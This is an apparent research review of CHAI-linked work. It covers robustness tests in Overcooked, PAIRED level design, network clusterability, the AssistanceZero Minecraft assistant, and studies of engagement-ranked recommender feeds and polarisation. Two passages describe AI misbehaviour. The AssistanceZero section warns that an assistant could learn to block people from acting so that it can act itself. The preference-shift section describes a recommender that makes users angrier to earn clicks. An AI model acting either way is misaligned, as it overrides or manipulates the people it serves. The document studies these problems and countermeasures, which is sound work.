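An agent that works with people must cope with unfamiliar behaviour as well as unfamiliar scenes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for 20 points. Researchers usually judge such agents by their average score, which is a poor measure of how they handle rare situations. Knott and colleagues borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers specify awkward inputs and the correct response to each.

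Some of the tests put the agent in unusual kitchens, such as one with a finished soup left on the counter. Others pair it with unusual partners, such as one who insists on walking through the spot where the agent stands. A third group requires memory, because the agent should notice if its partner has stopped moving and take over. The researchers kept only situations where the right action would be obvious to a person, and ran 50 trials to score each agent.

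None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual kitchens, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

When training games began from positions recorded in games between two people, the agents did better on the unit tests. Their average reward with new simulated partners stayed the same if they had trained with partners that imitated people, and fell if they had trained with planning programs. A designer who looked only at the average would have rejected the more robust agents. Mixing both kinds of partner in training raised the average but left the test results about the same as training with imitators alone. Knott and colleagues suspect that the average rose because the partners used to measure it were also a mixture of the two kinds.

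A perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because the tests cover only situations that the designers thought of. The tests also used programs as partners instead of people, because differences between people had made the results of early trials too noisy unless the samples were very large. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) has since adapted the game into a benchmark for language models, in which two agents have different kitchen equipment and must ask each other for help.

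### Levels built to expose weaknesses

Tests can show that an agent's training was too narrow, but someone still has to supply better training situations. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) automates this work. The designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings. Random settings rarely produce anything like a maze. An adversary rewarded when the learner fails can make the task impossible by walling off the goal.

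Their method, PAIRED, uses three agents. One builds levels, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to solve them. The builder and the antagonist both earn the regret:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The regret is 0 on an impossible level where both agents score 0, and also on an easy level where both score 0.9. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, it is 0.7. The builder therefore gains only from solvable levels that the protagonist has not mastered. When faster solutions score higher, regret tends to be largest on the easiest of these levels, so the difficulty rises as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret if the agents reach an equilibrium in which the builder and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible. They note that training several agents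 together does not always reach an equilibrium.

They then tested the protagonists on unseen, hand-designed levels, with 50 attempts per method. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a maze in 18%. Agents trained against a pure adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, a pure adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

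An agent that fails four mazes in five is still far from robust. The method also assumes a known reward function, so it prepares an agent for unforeseen situations but not for unknown preferences. Later methods that replay useful past levels outperformed PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED's performance comparable to theirs again, partly by rewarding more varied behaviour from the builder and the learners.

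### Looking for parts inside a network

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that a person or algorithm has produced. Another approach is to look inside the network, which would be easier if it had separate parts that engineers could study one at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts in the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection.

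They treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and connections are lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, trying to keep the total thickness of the lines between groups as low as possible. To calculate the score, called the n-cut, they took the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group and added up these shares. For example, two groups that each have a total weight of 10, of which 2 leads outside, give 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A lower score means the groups are easier to separate. Some sets of weights are easier to cut than others regardless of their arrangement, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again.

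One experiment trained simple, fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits while randomly switching off neurons, then removed 90% of the connections. These networks scored 8.35 on average, against 9.25 for their shuffled versions. About 70% of a group's connection weight led outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling. Each of the five networks scored lower than all 50 of its shuffled versions. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each scored lower than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though sometimes only slightly, as with ResNet-50, which scored 4.125 against 4.185.

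The structure seems to come with learning. Networks that could not learn a large set of random images with random labels were no easier to separate than their shuffled versions, but networks that memorised a smaller set were easier. But when the researchers removed connections from 40 small convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, none was easier to separate than all its shuffled versions. The same was true of 40 fully connected networks when the algorithm divided them into two groups instead of twelve.

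Groups of neurons that are easy to separate may still be hard to understand, because the n-cut uses only the weights, not what makes a neuron respond. A tightly connected group could do several unrelated jobs or only part of one. Two of the experiments give reasons for caution. Filan and colleagues had expected a network that handled both digits and pictures of lines to be easier to separate than a network for either alone, but it fell between the two. They also assigned neurons to ten groups at random before training and strengthened the connections within each group. With digits, this lowered the score to 5.75 after pruning, with no loss of accuracy. Clear divisions can therefore come from the starting weights rather than the structure of the task.

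Later work studied what the groups do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested them by disabling their neurons and comparing the effects with those of disabling random groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained reinforcement-learning networks to form modules and then identified the modules' functions.

### Assistance games at scale

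None of these five experiments tested question 10 of 2020, whether assistance games could be made practical. Earlier experiments on such games had used small grids and about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Both earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

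An assistant trained with a standard model-free algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses about the hidden house early in training were wrong and lost points. The best modified version built 7% of the house. This version also rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach an assistant to stop people from acting so that it can act instead.

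AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses these predictions to choose actions during training. Working with the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house.

Training also required a realistic simulated human. To build one, the researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and combined imitation of their play with planning. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward predicted real players poorly and led to the worst assistants. This supports CHAI's view that its usual models of human choice need replacing.

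Laidlaw and colleagues used the best simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper. The simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Sixteen real people then built houses under each condition. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero learned from the correction and removed others like them.

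This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but the conditions were favourable. The goal never changed, and the training program could score every block exactly. The imitator learned from only nine sessions with the expert helper, so more data might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, because moves in Minecraft are hard to judge in isolation.

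They left language models to future work, suggesting that chat messages could serve as actions and a hidden task description as the goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar idea, describing the user's intent in ordinary language, subtracting a penalty for each action from the reward, and using a language model to simulate the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* addresses the amount of computation needed. It identifies a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal her goal, making an exact solution computationally feasible, but tests the method only on a simple block-building task.

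Current training can leave models unlikely to ask questions even when they show signs of uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person tells a model which puzzle pieces to place. When researchers separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how uncertain they were, the models reported more uncertainty about vaguer instructions, but they requested clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instruction turns. In a related study of 210 people, those who saw only the model's default message accepted 78% of its wrong placements.

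## Studies of deployed platforms and work on social effects

CHAI treats recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, as a present-day case of the problem it wants to solve. In the April 2022 report, Russell writes that these systems choose what half the world's population views every day. He uses them as his example of the standard model and blames them for a movement towards extremes.

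This argument combines four claims that need different evidence: that platforms rank by engagement, that engagement is a poor measure of what users want, that ranking by engagement spreads divisive material, and that this material makes people more extreme.

The first claim is broadly right but too simple. Platforms earn money from advertising and want to keep users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that this goal is too vague to determine which post to show next, and engagement is a measurable substitute. Jonathan Stray, then a visiting scholar at CHAI, told Hendrix in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021) that no platform had relied on engagement alone for about five years. He said that all of them used dozens of other signals, and that Facebook had once accepted a 5% drop in time spent on its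 video product to improve a different measure. Engineers therefore do revise the objective, although the software optimizes each version as if it were correct.

### Inferring value from behaviour

People do not always value what they engage with. They may reply in anger, or click only to find out what a post is about. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) proposed optimizing instead for the probability that a user values an item, given all their interactions with it. Since nobody can observe value directly, the method needs an "anchor", a signal whose relationship to value the designer assumes. For Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on something they value.

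Researchers can use a rare signal of this kind to interpret common ones. For example, if people press the button on 10% of the notifications they do not value and on 1% of those they retweet, then they do not value 10% of the notifications they retweet.

This calculation fails if people are more likely to press the button after a particular action, and many do open a notification before deciding that they dislike it. Suppose they press the button on 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, and on 8% of all those they open. Then 40% of the opened notifications were unwanted, but a calculation with the general figure of 10% would give 80%. Milli and colleagues represented such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. They fitted it to three days of interactions with Twitter's algorithmic notifications. Each notification started with a 50% chance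 of being valued, and the network revised this after each action:

| Action | Without the link from opening to the button | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watches the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicks on a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replies | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stays on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

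Without the link, most actions counted as evidence against value. The full model also learned from combinations of actions. A long session on Twitter raised the probability to 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from her home screen, but only to 0.64 if she was already in the app when she clicked on it.

Like reward-rational choice, the method treats behaviour as evidence of hidden wants, but it estimates from data how much each action reveals. The estimates depend on untested assumptions, including that randomly chosen notifications had no value and that half of the algorithmically chosen ones had value. Milli and colleagues added the missing link after the simpler model gave implausible results, and judged the full model by whether its results were plausible. They did not compare those results with users' own answers or show that the model improved recommendations.

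### When users choose their own settings

Platforms can also study a feature's effects by letting users switch it off. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) examined whether observational studies of this kind could replace randomised experiments, which critics fault for requiring little consent. It covered four Twitter features: algorithmic push notifications, algorithmic emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, a random control group never received the feature. The treatment group received it by default, and between 1% and 10% opted out. The observational study ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with those who opted out.

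For the first three features, the observational estimates implied that personalisation reduces the time people spend on Twitter, whereas the experiments showed an increase. For the filter, the observational estimates had the right sign but exaggerated the fall in the number of strangers blocked by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Three standard corrections, using up to 12 traits such as account age and number of followers, did not fix these errors.

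An invented example shows how the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose 95 of every 100 users spend 20 minutes a day on Twitter without personalisation and 24 with it. The other five spend 60 minutes without it and 40 with it, so they opt out. The treatment group averages 25.8 minutes and the control group 22. Dividing the 3.8-minute difference by 0.95, the share of users who kept the feature, gives its true effect on them, an extra 4 minutes a day. Comparing them with the users who opted out gives an estimate of 36 minutes less (24 − 60).

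In this example, preference affects both the choice and the outcome. One correction made the real groups similar on almost all the recorded traits but still gave the wrong sign, so the groups probably differed in an important way that the researchers had not measured. That difference may have been preference, but Milli and colleagues could not rule out that the people who opted out were heavy users for other reasons. They call the problem a "Catch-22". Platforms give users control because nobody has an adequate model of what users want, but researchers need such a model to correct for users' choices in an observational study.

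The randomised experiments reliably measure a feature's average effect on blocking or time spent on a platform, but people can spend more time there out of either satisfaction or compulsion. Opting out is more direct evidence of a preference, though only for the few people who use the setting.

Both Twitter studies depended on inside access. Milli was an intern at the company, Belli worked there, and Hardt was a paid consultant. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that platforms rarely disclose their own experiments in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Later researchers have used browser extensions to study feeds from outside the platforms, and have asked users directly what they want.

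### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets collected for each of 806 US users in February 2023: the first ten in Twitter's algorithmic timeline and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17).

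Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. A timeline built from the tweets users said they wanted contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets users already agreed with. The researchers only rearranged tweets they had already collected, so this timeline does not show how people would respond to months of ranking by stated preference.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They compared the values that 715 US users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. On average, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans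 (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of the gap. People tended to like and repost content that matched their values, but among Democrats the correlation between replying to content and its match with their values was −0.07. X's algorithm has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The 2020 notification model estimated a 93% chance that a reply signals value. Notifications and feeds are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows why designers should check such estimates against what users say. The evidence on replies is limited because only 149 participants provided usable engagement data, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies contribute to the gap.

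### Whether it makes people more extreme

There is less support for Russell's final claim. Stray told Hendrix that the popular "filter bubble" theory seems to be false. Polarisation in the US had risen fastest among older people, who use the internet less, and many countries with heavy social media use had seen no increase. In two experiments, researchers asked people to stop using Facebook. Polarisation fell slightly in the US but rose in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people's offline contacts were less diverse than their online ones.

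*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) cites reviews that find a positive correlation between social media use and polarisation. But people choose how much to use social media, so this correlation may mislead in the same way as the observational estimates on Twitter.

Randomised experiments on ranking have mostly found no effect on polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises several that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. Chronological feeds, fewer posts from like-minded sources and the removal of reshared posts all left political attitudes unchanged. A 2026 experiment that switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change their dislike of the other side. The main exception is a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who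 moved polarising posts down X users' feeds for ten days. This narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

These results do not prove that ranking is harmless, since an experiment that changes some people's feeds cannot detect effects that reach everyone, such as politicians writing angrier posts because the algorithm ranks such posts higher. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) call the causal evidence inconclusive and want research to explain how platforms produce collective outcomes. There is good evidence that engagement ranking promoted divisive posts on Twitter, but not that it drove whole societies to extremes.

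### Ranking for less division

An algorithm could still reduce polarisation that it did not cause. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) starts from this idea and aims for "conflict transformation", which makes disagreement more constructive instead of trying to end it. Stray considers changes to what content a platform allows, how it ranks that content, and how it presents it. Showing people more from the other side, a common proposal, can increase hostility, so he suggests selecting for civility as well as diversity. On presentation, he told Hendrix about a study in which replacing the "like" button with a "respect" button led more people to endorse sound arguments they disagreed with.

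Nobody had tested such measures at scale, and conflicts differ between countries, so Stray emphasises measurement most. Platforms could monitor polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 to 100. They could use the results to judge new features and, if necessary, include the ratings in the algorithm's objective so that it does not create conflict as a side effect.

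By CHAI's own reasoning, a polarisation score could become another fixed and imperfect objective. Tech Policy Press's *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* raises the related objection that rewarding agreement too strongly could silence some views, for instance by pushing climate campaigners to soften bad news.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts. On average across the five rankings, an index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly users rated their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it grows in the US over two and a half years on average. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect individually.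 One added news from a balanced set of reliable sources (−0.044), and the other moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down (−0.042).

Daily use changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. But users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so reducing division can conflict with satisfying users. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

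The extension worked only on desktop computers and left other people's feeds unchanged, so Stray and colleagues expect that platforms could achieve more, though this has not been tested. The result also does not show that the platforms' normal rankings caused the polarisation, because added news could reduce hostility that had other causes.

### Systems that change what people want

The trial changed people's attitudes deliberately. In 2020, CHAI had asked about machines that change people's preferences because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones, but after seeing ten angry posts she clicks on 50% of them. A system that optimizes only for the next click shows her calm posts and gets 30 clicks from 100 posts. One that plans ahead shows her only angry posts and gets 47 clicks, 2 from the first ten posts and 45 from the rest.

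*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell lists in the 2023 report, addresses this incentive. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised the recommender for causing changes outside a range they treated as safe, such as those expected without its influence. In simulations, this prevented manipulation while preserving engagement, although someone must still decide which changes are safe.

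Simulations can also exaggerate a recommender's influence, because the designer decides how the simulated users respond. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained to reduce polarisation drew simulated users' beliefs into a left-leaning group, a right-leaning group and a smaller one in the centre. The real users in the six-month trial changed far less.

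### Policy work

CHAI's policy work covered employment as well as social media. In December 2020, it held a workshop with the World Economic Forum at which more than 100 economists, AI experts, science fiction authors and others imagined economies transformed by AI. The Forum's report *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) grew out of this and other workshops. It describes desirable futures, such as ones with widely shared prosperity or more fulfilling jobs, rather than predicting what will happen.

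Russell writes in the 2023 report that his involvement was "instrumental in elevating recommender systems" to high-risk status in the EU's AI Act. Committees of the European Parliament voted in May 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, and the full Parliament agreed in June, but the final law of 2024 leaves them out. Its list does include the narrower category of systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems and to offer a version that does not rely on profiling. Russell mentions several calls with members of the Parliament and with Commission negotiators, which show that he had access but not that he changed the text.

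Stray co-wrote a brief in the US Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google* on whether the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts also covers recommendations. The brief argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on the kind of algorithm it used, because rules against particular algorithms could discourage safer designs. The Court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on whether the law covers recommendations.
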